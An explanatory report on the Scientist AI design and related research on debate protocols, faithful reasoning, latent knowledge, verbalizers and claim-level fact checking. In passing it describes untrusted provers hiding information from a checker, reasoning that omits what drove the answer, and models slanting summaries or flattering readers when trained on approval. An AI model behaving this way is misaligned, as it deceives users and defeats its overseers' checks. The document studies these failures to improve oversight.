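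In the new protocol, the estimator only has to express reasonable doubt. If there are ten smaller claims and one of them is false, it can give each a 0.1 chance of being false. The prover then picks one of the claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It earns a reward proportional to the size of the error, but only if it gets the direction right. The debate continues on that claim, and human judgment settles the last step.

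If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it will probably pick a true claim, where the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimator's error is at most 0.01. The dishonest prover therefore gains very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from profiting, using computation comparable to the prover's. This supports LawZero's view that a neutral estimator can restrain an untrusted generator. The result is theoretical and holds only under several conditions.

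One condition is that correct arguments must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. With 60 studies, 40 are favorable, and errors would have to undermine ten of those to remove the majority. A 1% doubt about each study can therefore cause at most a 4% doubt about the majority. A proof with 1,000 essential steps is much more fragile, since a 0.1% doubt about each step could, in the worst case, undermine the whole proof. The protocol may reject a correct argument of this kind because it can't distinguish the argument from a false one. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

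The guarantee also requires that each claim split into only a few parts. The computation that the theorem allows the estimator grows more than eightfold with each additional part, so the guarantee quickly becomes impractical for long lists of reasons.

Scientist AI also lacks some features that make this debate work. The prover is rewarded for finding errors in the estimator's probabilities, but Bengio and colleagues describe no such reward for the Explainer. The debate also ends with a human judgment, while the Predictor's probabilities are checked against each other and the training data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol lacks the Bayesian structure of Scientist AI and hope that future work can combine features of the different approaches.

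Even a combined system might not prevent one-sided explanations. The theorem concerns whether the prover's answer to the original question is correct, so a prover with two sound ways to support a correct answer could use either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to stop debaters from hiding information in the smaller claims.

Related work trains models to write arguments that are easier to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite an early example, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues. Legibility would help a reader follow an explanation from Scientist AI, but it wouldn't make the explanation balanced. A short, clear list of reasons to take the drug is legible but one-sided, and it may persuade people more effectively than a muddled list.

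### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many current chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them the closest working comparison to the Explainer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. A tester can check this by adding an irrelevant detail, such as the user's guess, to a medical question and seeing whether the answer moves towards it. If it does, but the reasoning discusses only the medical evidence, the reasoning has left out part of the cause.

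Written reasoning can also show a bias that isn't visible in the final answer, such as the selective use of evidence that Sathyanathan and colleagues found, though readers will miss any influence that never appeared in the reasoning.

The length of the reasoning is a poor guide to its quality, so an explanation doesn't deserve more trust for being long. In Potash's test, the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used about 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer. Three less consistent models used between 4,400 and 7,200. When he reworded a question, the versions on which a model reasoned for longer weren't reliably more consistent either.

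Unlike a chatbot's written reasoning, the Explainer's statements can enter the calculation directly. If new evidence lowers the probability of proper blinding from 0.6 to 0.2, and the other estimates stay the same, the answer has to fall from 0.54 to $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.38$. A chatbot can write "the trial was probably not blinded" and then give the same answer as before. Bengio and colleagues also want training to adjust the Predictor according to how well the statements help it predict, so that explanations don't keep statements that contribute nothing.

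This advantage depends on how the system produced the number. Fornasiere and colleagues write that predictions "must flow through an interpretable structure", but the July paper also allows the Predictor to answer directly. If it answers directly and the Explainer supplies reasons afterwards, those reasons didn't produce the answer, even if their probabilities fit it perfectly. If the system averages over 100 sets of statements and shows one, the user sees a set that contributed 1% of the average. The display should at least show which of these happened.

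The explanation also stops at the Predictor's estimates. It shows that the answer depends on a 0.6 chance of proper blinding, but not why the Predictor assigned 0.6, so it wouldn't reveal any optimism picked up from human writing. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose letting a person or another AI ask for a deeper justification of each argument. The Explainer might then propose "The placebo tasted different from the drug" as a reason to doubt the blinding. But the Predictor would have to rate that statement too, so every line of questioning ends in a number that the network produced without an explanation.

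Experimenters could test much of this on a trained system. They could change the evidence for one statement and check whether the answer changes by the amount the formula requires, or add a user's opinion and check whether its influence appears in the explanation. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI at scale.

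### Knowledge that no statement expresses

Bengio and colleagues say in the July paper that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer can express only what fits into statements, and they acknowledge that the network's internal calculations could contain beliefs that never reach the Explainer.

Suppose the Predictor's network has learned to respond to a subtle pattern in the digits of the trial's data, one that usually appears when somebody has invented the results. No statement about the pattern ever comes up, but the pattern lowers the Predictor's estimates. The drug now has a 0.25 chance of working if the trial was properly blinded and a 0.125 chance if it wasn't. The average is

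$$0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.20.$$

The direct answer is also 0.20, so the probabilities are consistent. That number may be an excellent estimate, but a patient who reads the explanation will conclude that the drug is unpromising whether or not the trial was blinded, and won't know that the data may be fake.

Bengio and colleagues are more concerned about a hidden process that steers the system towards harm. They argue that such a process would have to either appear in the explanations or produce many coordinated errors, which training would penalize. They therefore claim that their safety argument doesn't require completely solving the problem of latent knowledge. This reasoning doesn't apply to the fake data, because the Predictor makes no errors there for training to penalize.

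A user could still discover the problem by asking for the probability that the trial's data are genuine, if the Predictor had learned to connect the pattern with the idea of invented data. If it had learned only that drugs with such data tend to fail, it might give a reassuring answer to that question too.

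## Turning probabilities back into ordinary language

A renderer still has to turn the Predictor's numbers and the Explainer's statements into an answer that a patient can easily read. The formal safety argument by Bengio and colleagues covers only the Predictor, not the renderer.

Renderers differ in how much freedom they have over the wording. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.54 to "The drug relieves migraines better than a placebo", and the patient has said that they are hopeful about the drug. The table shows what four renderers might write. (The outputs are invented.)

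| Renderer | Possible output | What it adds or removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | "The probability that the drug relieves migraines better than a placebo is 0.54." | Adds nothing to the proposition and its number |
| Fixed scale of words | "It is about as likely as not that the drug relieves migraines better than a placebo." | Replaces 0.54 with a phrase that covers 33% to 66% |
| Model trained to put probabilities into prose | "I estimate a 54% chance that the drug relieves migraines better than a placebo. My main doubt is whether the trial was properly blinded." | Adds a speaker who has doubts, and picks one reason to mention |
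| Chat model with the probabilities as notes | "It's wonderful that you're staying hopeful! This drug is a promising option for migraines, though everyone responds differently." | Adds praise, encouragement and a vague hedge, and drops the number |

### Templates and fixed scales of words

A person writes a template once and a program fills in the blanks, so nothing in this step is learned from human text. Everybody gets the same sentence, with no praise for a hopeful patient and no softer wording for a worried one. But the template repeats the wording of the proposition, so if someone asks about "this breakthrough drug", the answer will include "breakthrough". The designer also has to decide whether to report a 54% chance that the drug works, a 46% chance that it doesn't, or both, since the two may leave different impressions.

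Some readers prefer words to numbers, and a program can look up the right phrase on a fixed scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has used such a scale for years. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out how the panel's authors should express uncertainty. The main terms are:

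| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

GreenFacts, a website that summarizes scientific reports, lists three additional terms: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

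The ranges overlap, so a probability of 0.54 is both "about as likely as not" and "more likely than not". Both phrases are accurate, but the second sounds more encouraging. A program that chose whichever phrase would please the patient would reintroduce flattery while still using the official scale. It could also hedge by calling a probability of 0.97 "likely" when "extremely likely" fits too. A simple rule, such as always using the narrowest range that fits, would remove the choice.

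Even with a rule, a small bias near a boundary on the scale could affect the reader more than a large one in the middle of a range. Raising a probability from 0.65 to 0.67 changes the phrase from "about as likely as not" to "likely", while raising it from 0.40 to 0.60 does not change it.

Most readers also don't interpret the terms as the IPCC does. Budescu, Broomell and Por's *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* examined this problem in the panel's reports, and early studies found that the American public misread the terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues' *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* then tested the terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, only 27% of about 10,000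 participants interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when people also saw the numerical ranges.

Even if the renderer never hedges, readers can take a phrase to be less certain than the probability behind it. The Predictor might give 0.95, the renderer might correctly print "very likely", and the reader might take this to mean 0.75. One of the researchers also said that people's opinions affected their interpretations, so a hopeful patient and a skeptical one could infer different probabilities from the same phrase.

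Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC print numbers beside the words and let authors narrow the range when the data justify it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". A renderer for Scientist AI could give a single number, as in "about as likely as not (54%)". This keeps the wording for readers who prefer it and is harder to misread than a wide range.

Another drawback of borrowing the IPCC's vocabulary is that a word like "likely" may mean something more specific in the Predictor's answers than in a climate report. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the panel's terms are neither frequentist nor Bayesian probabilities, because the panel uses both kinds of statistics to calculate them. On Dethier's reading, "likely" expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method, whereas the Predictor's 0.54 estimates a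 Bayesian posterior.

### Text scored by the forecasts readers make

A developer could train a model to write whatever leaves readers with the right probability, instead of fixing the words in advance. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. Because the definition refers to readers, the same text can be calibrated for one audience and not for another.

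Training applies the logarithmic scoring rule to the reader's forecast, so a text does best on average when it leaves the reader at the correct probability. If the correct probability for the migraine drug is 0.54, a text that leaves the reader there gets an average penalty of 0.690. A more encouraging text that leaves the reader at 0.70 gets an average penalty of 0.746, so training discourages the exaggeration.

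Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They first had the model write many paragraphs for the same request. A stronger model then merged these into one paragraph, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. For example, if 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer to a trivia question, the merged paragraph might state that answer with 90% confidence. Finally, they trained Llama on the merged paragraphs so that it learned to write such statements itself.

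Band and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with the scoring rule as the reward. Collecting a human forecast for every paragraph would have been too slow, so they trained a model to stand in for human readers. One part picked out the possible answers in a paragraph, and another estimated the probability that the paragraph implied for each.

With this method, readers' forecasts were much better calibrated than forecasts based on text from versions of Llama trained only for factual accuracy, and at least about as accurate. This was true for both human readers and a language model simulating a reader. With the simulated reader, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions, although all the training questions were trivia. The small model's calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, though it got far more facts wrong.

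These results may be better than a patient would get from such a system. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answers, which is hard for someone who has hoped for a migraine cure for years.

The trained model also kept some habits of human writing. In a sample biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, it put its confidence at 75% that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. But it also called him "renowned" and was "certain" that he had "a profound impact" on the sport, though it was unsure whether Byrne, a South African, was born in Ireland or Scotland. The training questions were about facts, so training didn't penalize unsupported praise unless it worsened a forecast.

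A system can still hedge by choosing vague claims. In the biography test, models trained to express confidence got a larger share of their claims right than models trained only for accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute part of this to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A renderer for the migraine drug could do the same by writing "the drug affects some people's symptoms", which is almost certainly true but doesn't answer the question.

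The reward could even encourage persuasion. Suppose a skeptical patient reads "54%" but still puts the drug's chances at 0.40, for a penalty of 0.730. A touching story about someone whose migraines stopped might raise the patient's forecast to 0.54 and lower the penalty to 0.690. Training would favor the story, because the reward depends on the forecast, not on how the text produced it. Band and colleagues' substitute reader mostly had to find stated confidences in the text, so it probably created little pressure to persuade. Training on real readers would create more. If the reward depended on readers' approval instead of their forecasts, training would favor flattery directly.

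The later method by Damani and colleagues scores the confidence a model writes after its answer, without using a reader's response to the text. It therefore doesn't reward touching stories, but it also doesn't measure the impression the rest of the text leaves.

A developer working with Scientist AI could also score readers' forecasts against the Predictor's 0.54 instead of the eventual answer. The developer could then train the renderer on questions that nobody can answer yet. The renderer would also learn to convey the Predictor's mistakes accurately, which is right for a component whose only job is to express the number.

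### What a chat model does to a qualified claim

An ordinary chat model is the least restricted renderer. It would write a reply using the proposition, the 0.54 and the Explainer's statements as notes. It has learned from human text how people comfort, encourage and hedge, and later training rewarded replies that raters liked. This step can therefore bring back everything that the restriction to probabilities removed.

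Translating a probability into ordinary language can also change the claim while keeping the number. Suppose the proposition that a drug beats a placebo has a probability of 0.54. "The drug has about an even chance of helping you" is a different claim, because a drug can beat a placebo and still help only one patient in three.

Research shows that summaries of scientific work easily lose qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary turned a result about particular people into a general claim, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice.

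In one case, the original conclusion was that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B left out the dose, the comparison and the time limit, and called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Of the study's 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first with only a request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

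| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model except Claude. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

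Models may overgeneralize partly because they imitate scientists, who often overgeneralize in their own papers. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that human raters prefer confident answers that seem widely applicable, so later training may have rewarded such answers. The study can't separate these explanations. The experts' results do show that it's possible to summarize without overgeneralizing, and that it matters whose writing a model imitates.

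The figures probably overstate the harm. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening a claim but often misleads nobody. The models are also at least a year and a half old. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in newer models, so it may now work better for summaries too. None of the texts came with a list of probabilities, which a chat model can copy. Still, "0.54" is a qualification like "over 26 weeks", and a model may drop it because the reply reads more smoothly without it.

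### Whether descriptions of internal states add content of their own

A chat model's training may already favor some answer about migraine drugs, and its reply could reflect that answer instead of the Predictor's. The closest test of this risk comes from research on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. In some of this research, one language model, called the verbalizer, describes the activations of another, called the target. The verbalizer's task is like the renderer's because both must turn another system's numbers into prose without adding claims of their own.

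Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that verbalizers often fail at this. They started with questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations got 64% right when both it and the target were versions of Llama 3. But an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw only the target's input text also got 64%. High scores on these questions therefore couldn't show that the verbalizer had learned anything about the target's internal state.

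Li and colleagues then trained targets on biographies of invented people. In one version, the details fitted stereotypes about the names, and the verbalizer identified the person's country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people and trained a new target, the figure fell to 3%, so the verbalizer had apparently been guessing from the names. When the attributes were also invented, the verbalizer got nothing right, although the target had learned the facts.

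Li and colleagues got an even clearer result when they reversed the arrangement and trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the invented facts. When the verbalizer described the target's activations, its answers matched the invented biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. A renderer with the same fault would present its own assessment of the migraine drug as the Predictor's.

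Later work shows that verbalizers can convey some real information. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples of several kinds, then repeated the test with shuffled biographies, giving the target only a person's name. The training raised accuracy in open models from about 5% to about 14%, and the verbalizer for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. In another test, the target hinted at a secret word that it had been trained never to say. The verbalizer identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internal state. But Karvonen and colleagues report that their verbalizers often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information.

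A verbalizer might also reconstruct the target's input text and answer from that. Li and colleagues showed that this shortcut could match verbalizers on many of the older questions, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes it as an obstacle to evaluation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), however, three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, processed the same text. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy, so it must have used something besides the text.

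A newer kind of verbalizer learns without labeled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description, with a higher reward for a closer match. The descriptions captured real information about the target model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model. About half the time, the couplet no longer ended with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

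But the descriptions also contained false details, usually related to the right subject. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Before its main training, the verbalizer was trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which used short paragraphs with bold headings. It kept this style, although the later reward did not require it. A renderer that starts as a chat model could likewise keep that model's style.

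*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured false details in the descriptions written by four verbalizers that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the target had read. The descriptions were still informative enough that a model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the rebuilt activations improved. Their check may sometimes be too strict, because a description could correctly report something the target inferred that isn't in the text.

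The usual reward can also fail to credit correct information. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the rebuilding model has to give a single best guess, and its lowest expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the directions that remain. Left and right cancel out, just as all four directions do, so the error is 2 with or without the description. Lek and colleagues designed a reward that takes account of the whole set of remaining possibilities. For the model Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, with little change in how informative the descriptions were. That is a real improvement, but most of the claims were still unsupported.

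Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. A renderer's reply can likewise contain enough information to recover the probability and still say something wrong. Suppose a developer has a second program read the finished reply and recover the probability, then rewards the renderer when the result is 0.54. The reply "Your optimism is well founded, because this drug has a 54% chance of beating a placebo" would pass, because the program checks only the number and not the claim about the reader's optimism.

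Comparing two descriptions doesn't show which parts are genuine either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared two kinds of verbalizer on the same activations and found that their descriptions shared only a minority of concepts. The verbalizers may have described different parts of the activations, or each may have added concepts that weren't there.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested five ways to measure how sure a verbalizer is of a secret word. Asking it to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. When the tester could list the possible words in advance, having the verbalizer score each one gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. This supports getting probabilities for specific propositions before anyone writes prose, instead of asking a chat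 model to add a confidence to a finished paragraph.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the verbalizer's job between two models. The first writes out the text it recovers from an activation, and the second answers questions using only that text. In tests on clinical summaries, this system invented patients' names far less often than verbalizers that answered directly. A person can also read the intermediate text to see whether a mistake was already there or the second model introduced it.

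Scientist AI has this separation from the start, because the Predictor computes its probabilities before the renderer writes anything. The renderer's task is also much easier than a verbalizer's. A verbalizer has to explain activations, which people can't read directly, while the renderer works from a list of readable statements with a probability beside each one. A person or a program can therefore compare every sentence of the reply with that list.

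## Checking prose claim by claim before it is released

A chat model's draft can go back to the Predictor before anyone reads it. The system would split the draft into claims, get a probability for each, and correct any claim stated with too much or too little confidence. Researchers who measure the accuracy of chatbots have used most of these steps since 2023, though the July paper by Bengio and colleagues doesn't set out this procedure.

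### Comparing stated confidence with the Predictor's probability

The check would have four steps:

1. A language model splits the draft into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the drug".
2. The same model records how confident the draft is in each claim. Words need a scale like the IPCC's, and a flat statement might count as at least 95%.
3. The Predictor gives each claim a probability.
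4. A program compares the two figures. If they differ by more than a set margin, it corrects the wording or deletes the claim.

Here is how this might work on a reply to the hopeful migraine patient, using the probabilities from the earlier examples.

| Sentence in the draft | Stated confidence | Predictor's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's wonderful that you're staying hopeful!" | None | None | Stays, because it contains no claim to check |
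| "The drug very likely beats a placebo." | At least 90% | 0.54 | Becomes "There is a 54% chance that the drug beats a placebo" |
| "The trial was properly blinded." | At least 95% | 0.6 | Becomes "The trial was probably blinded (60%)" |
| "There is a 90% chance that a second laboratory has confirmed the effect on pain signals." | 90% | 0.9 | Stays |

A claim with a low probability can still be reported accurately if the prose states that probability, as "there is a 54% chance" does for a claim at 0.54. Correcting a claim is usually safer than deleting it. If a draft warns "The relief fades after a month" and the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4, deleting the warning would leave only the good news. Changing it to "There is a 40% chance that the relief fades after a month" would correct the warning and keep it in the text.

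### From counting supported facts to estimating probabilities

The best-known early version is *FActScore* (2023), which measures the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. It splits an answer $y$ into a set $A_y$ of "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks them against a knowledge source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A_y}.$$

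An answer with 18 supported facts out of 20 scores 0.9. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind this score: whether the source supports a fact is beyond reasonable dispute, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for a biography but not for a reply about a new drug, where trials conflict and a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong launch date.

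SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced the fixed source with web searches. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model splits the answer into facts, searches for evidence on each, and judges whether the results support it. SAFE also rewrites vague references and drops claims it judges irrelevant. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), critics found that this filtering removes many checkable claims. Their alternative, VeriScore, is meant to extract only checkable claims, using the surrounding sentences as context.

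*FactReasoner* (2025) comes closest to what the Predictor would do. It puts the claims and the retrieved passages into one probabilistic model and calculates a posterior probability for each claim. In its worked example, a claim ends up at 0.32, so it is probably false. But every claim starts at 0.5, however strange it is, while the Predictor would start from a probability based on everything it had learned. FactReasoner also counts claims at 0.51 and 0.99 equally as supported, which loses the information needed to correct a draft's stated confidence.

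Other systems already delete claims automatically. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each claim and keeps only those that score above a threshold set using labeled answers. The score depends on how closely a retrieved document resembles both the question and the claim. This resemblance is weak evidence that a claim is true, since "the drug beats a placebo" and "the drug does not beat a placebo" resemble much the same documents.

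Checkers can be very accurate when a claim comes down to arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that a system called VeriFin accepted none of 600 false financial claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. VeriFin looks up the figures in companies' filings and has a solver check the calculation. (The result covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how many true ones VeriFin would reject.)

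The evidence for checking ordinary prose claim by claim is mixed, partly because splitting the prose into claims can itself introduce errors. "The drug works only in patients under 40" might become "The drug works" and "The patients are under 40", and neither means what the original did. The survey found no criterion that guarantees a split will preserve truth. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the underlying conflict, which is that checking calls for small, isolated facts, but interpreting those facts often requires the whole claim. A perfect Predictor wouldn't fix this, because it would give the correct probability for a claim that the original text didn't make.

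### The probability that a whole text is true

Suppose a reply makes ten independent claims, and each has a probability of 0.95. The chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} = 0.60.$$

If a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, the expected share of true claims is 95%, so the reply would score well on a measure like FActScore. Yet about two in five such replies would contain at least one error. With 30 claims, the chance that all are true falls to 0.21. For a ten-claim reply to be entirely true 95% of the time, each claim would need a probability of about 0.995, and few interesting claims about a new drug would reach that.

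Real claims are rarely independent. If all ten rest on one fact and stand or fall together, the chance that all are true is 0.95. If no two of them can be false at once, it is only 0.50, because the ten 5% chances of error add up. A checker that rates each claim separately can't distinguish these cases. The Predictor can, because it accepts a context. The system would ask for the first claim's probability, then the second's given that the first is true, and so on, and multiply the results:

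$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} Q(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, x).$$

Suppose a trial has a 0.6 chance of having been properly blinded. The drug has a 0.7 chance of working if the trial was properly blinded, and a 0.54 chance overall. The chance that both claims are true is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.54 would give 0.32, which is too low because the claims are not independent.

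The joint probability matters more for some texts than for others. One false step can invalidate a proof, but a list of ten gardening tips is still useful if one is wrong. Attaching 95% to each claim is honest in both cases, but few readers will work out the joint probability of 0.60 for themselves. The system could add, "There is about a 40% chance that at least one of these statements is wrong."

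### Praise, tone and omission

The praise in the migraine reply stayed in because it was never sent to the Predictor. Claim extraction normally skips such sentences. Under the instructions in *TriQua* (2026), another factuality checker, a model picks out specific claims about the world and sets aside pure advice such as "You should verify this". So "You should ask your doctor for this drug" would also be released without a probability, although it may affect the patient more than anything else in the reply. A stricter system could delete every sentence that makes no checkable claim, but the result would be close to a template.

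Tone can also change while the claim stays the same. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used a model to restate 191,817 claims in different styles and a model to judge whether each version still answered the same yes-or-no question. The judge found that 97.2% of the authoritative versions and 94.4% of the emotional ones did. A renderer can therefore often make a claim more stirring without changing the probability it should get.

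Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured what models do with this freedom. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favor of a decision and three against, and had models summarize them. The instructions were either neutral or gave the model an institutional goal, such as enrolling more families in an insurance plan. They tested 12 model set-ups, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4.

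Summaries written with a goal still contained about 99% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the unfavorable ones. But favorable facts moved ahead of unfavorable ones in all 12 set-ups, significantly so in 11, and the wording became more favorable to the goal in all 12. One summary described a yearly maximum of $8,900 in costs as "just $8,900" and added that a restriction kept premiums low, which none of the supplied facts supported. A claim-by-claim check could remove the remark about premiums but would not remove the word "just".

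Two annotators noticed some of this distortion. They had all six facts and compared the neutral and goal-driven summaries for the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. In their judgments, the goal-driven summary gave too favorable an impression 56% of the time for the high-scoring pairs and 14% for the low-scoring ones. An ordinary patient, who doesn't have the full list of facts, would probably notice less.

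Omission was rare in this test, perhaps because each model had only six facts to fit into a summary. A chat model with 50 statements about a drug would have to leave most of them out. FActScore can't detect a bad choice of facts, because it measures only whether the included facts are right, and a shorter answer can even score higher. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a measure called F1@100, which also gives credit for the number of supported facts, up to 100. But it doesn't measure how important each fact is, so ten facts about the drug's packaging could make up for leaving out the unpublished trial.

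VeriFact, a 2025 method described in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), builds a list of reference facts for each answer. A missing fact can then count against the answer, but only if it is on the list. The check therefore depends on what the list's writer includes, much as one-sided explanations depend on what the Explainer proposes.

### True statements in a misleading order

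*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether checkers notice when a story puts true events in the wrong order. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The misleading version reports the same events but puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence, which shifts the blame onto Amy.

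The benchmark starts from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the one before it. In the easiest versions, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest versions, 5% to 15% were.

Zheng and colleagues scored each checker by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen accurate text above a randomly chosen misleading one. Random guessing would score 50%.

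| Checker | What it compares with the source | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Individual facts | 50.45% |
| AlignScore | Individual sentences | 56.63% |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 64.23% |
| DoveScore | Individual facts and the order of events | 65.25% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even on the easiest versions, as one would expect from a method that discards the order before checking anything. A better model for judging the individual facts wouldn't help.

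Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DoveScore, multiplies the share of correct events by a score for their order. If a story contains ten true events but has 36 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, its order score is 0.2, so its overall score is 0.2 instead of 1. The improvement was modest, and Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step needs the most work. All the models tested are old, so current ones may be considerably better at reading the whole text.

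The weakness also affects models that aren't acting as checkers. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 12 of 14 models accepted unsupported conclusions more than 65% of the time when given misleading selections of true reports. They also found that checking for direct support raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

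The Predictor could check the order of events if someone turned it into propositions, such as "The violence happened before Amy went out with John". Ten events need only nine such propositions, one for each neighboring pair. The suggestion that the outing caused the violence is harder to check this way because the story never states it.

### The release check for numerical answers

The check that decides whether Scientist AI releases a number or returns "noprediction" concerns the answer's effects and not its truth. The designers first name a harmful event $H$. The Predictor then estimates the probability of $H$ if the system releases its answer $q$, and again if it withholds it. Bengio and colleagues compare the two in log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

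$$\Delta = \max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold})\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is the context, which can include the user's earlier queries. The system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$.

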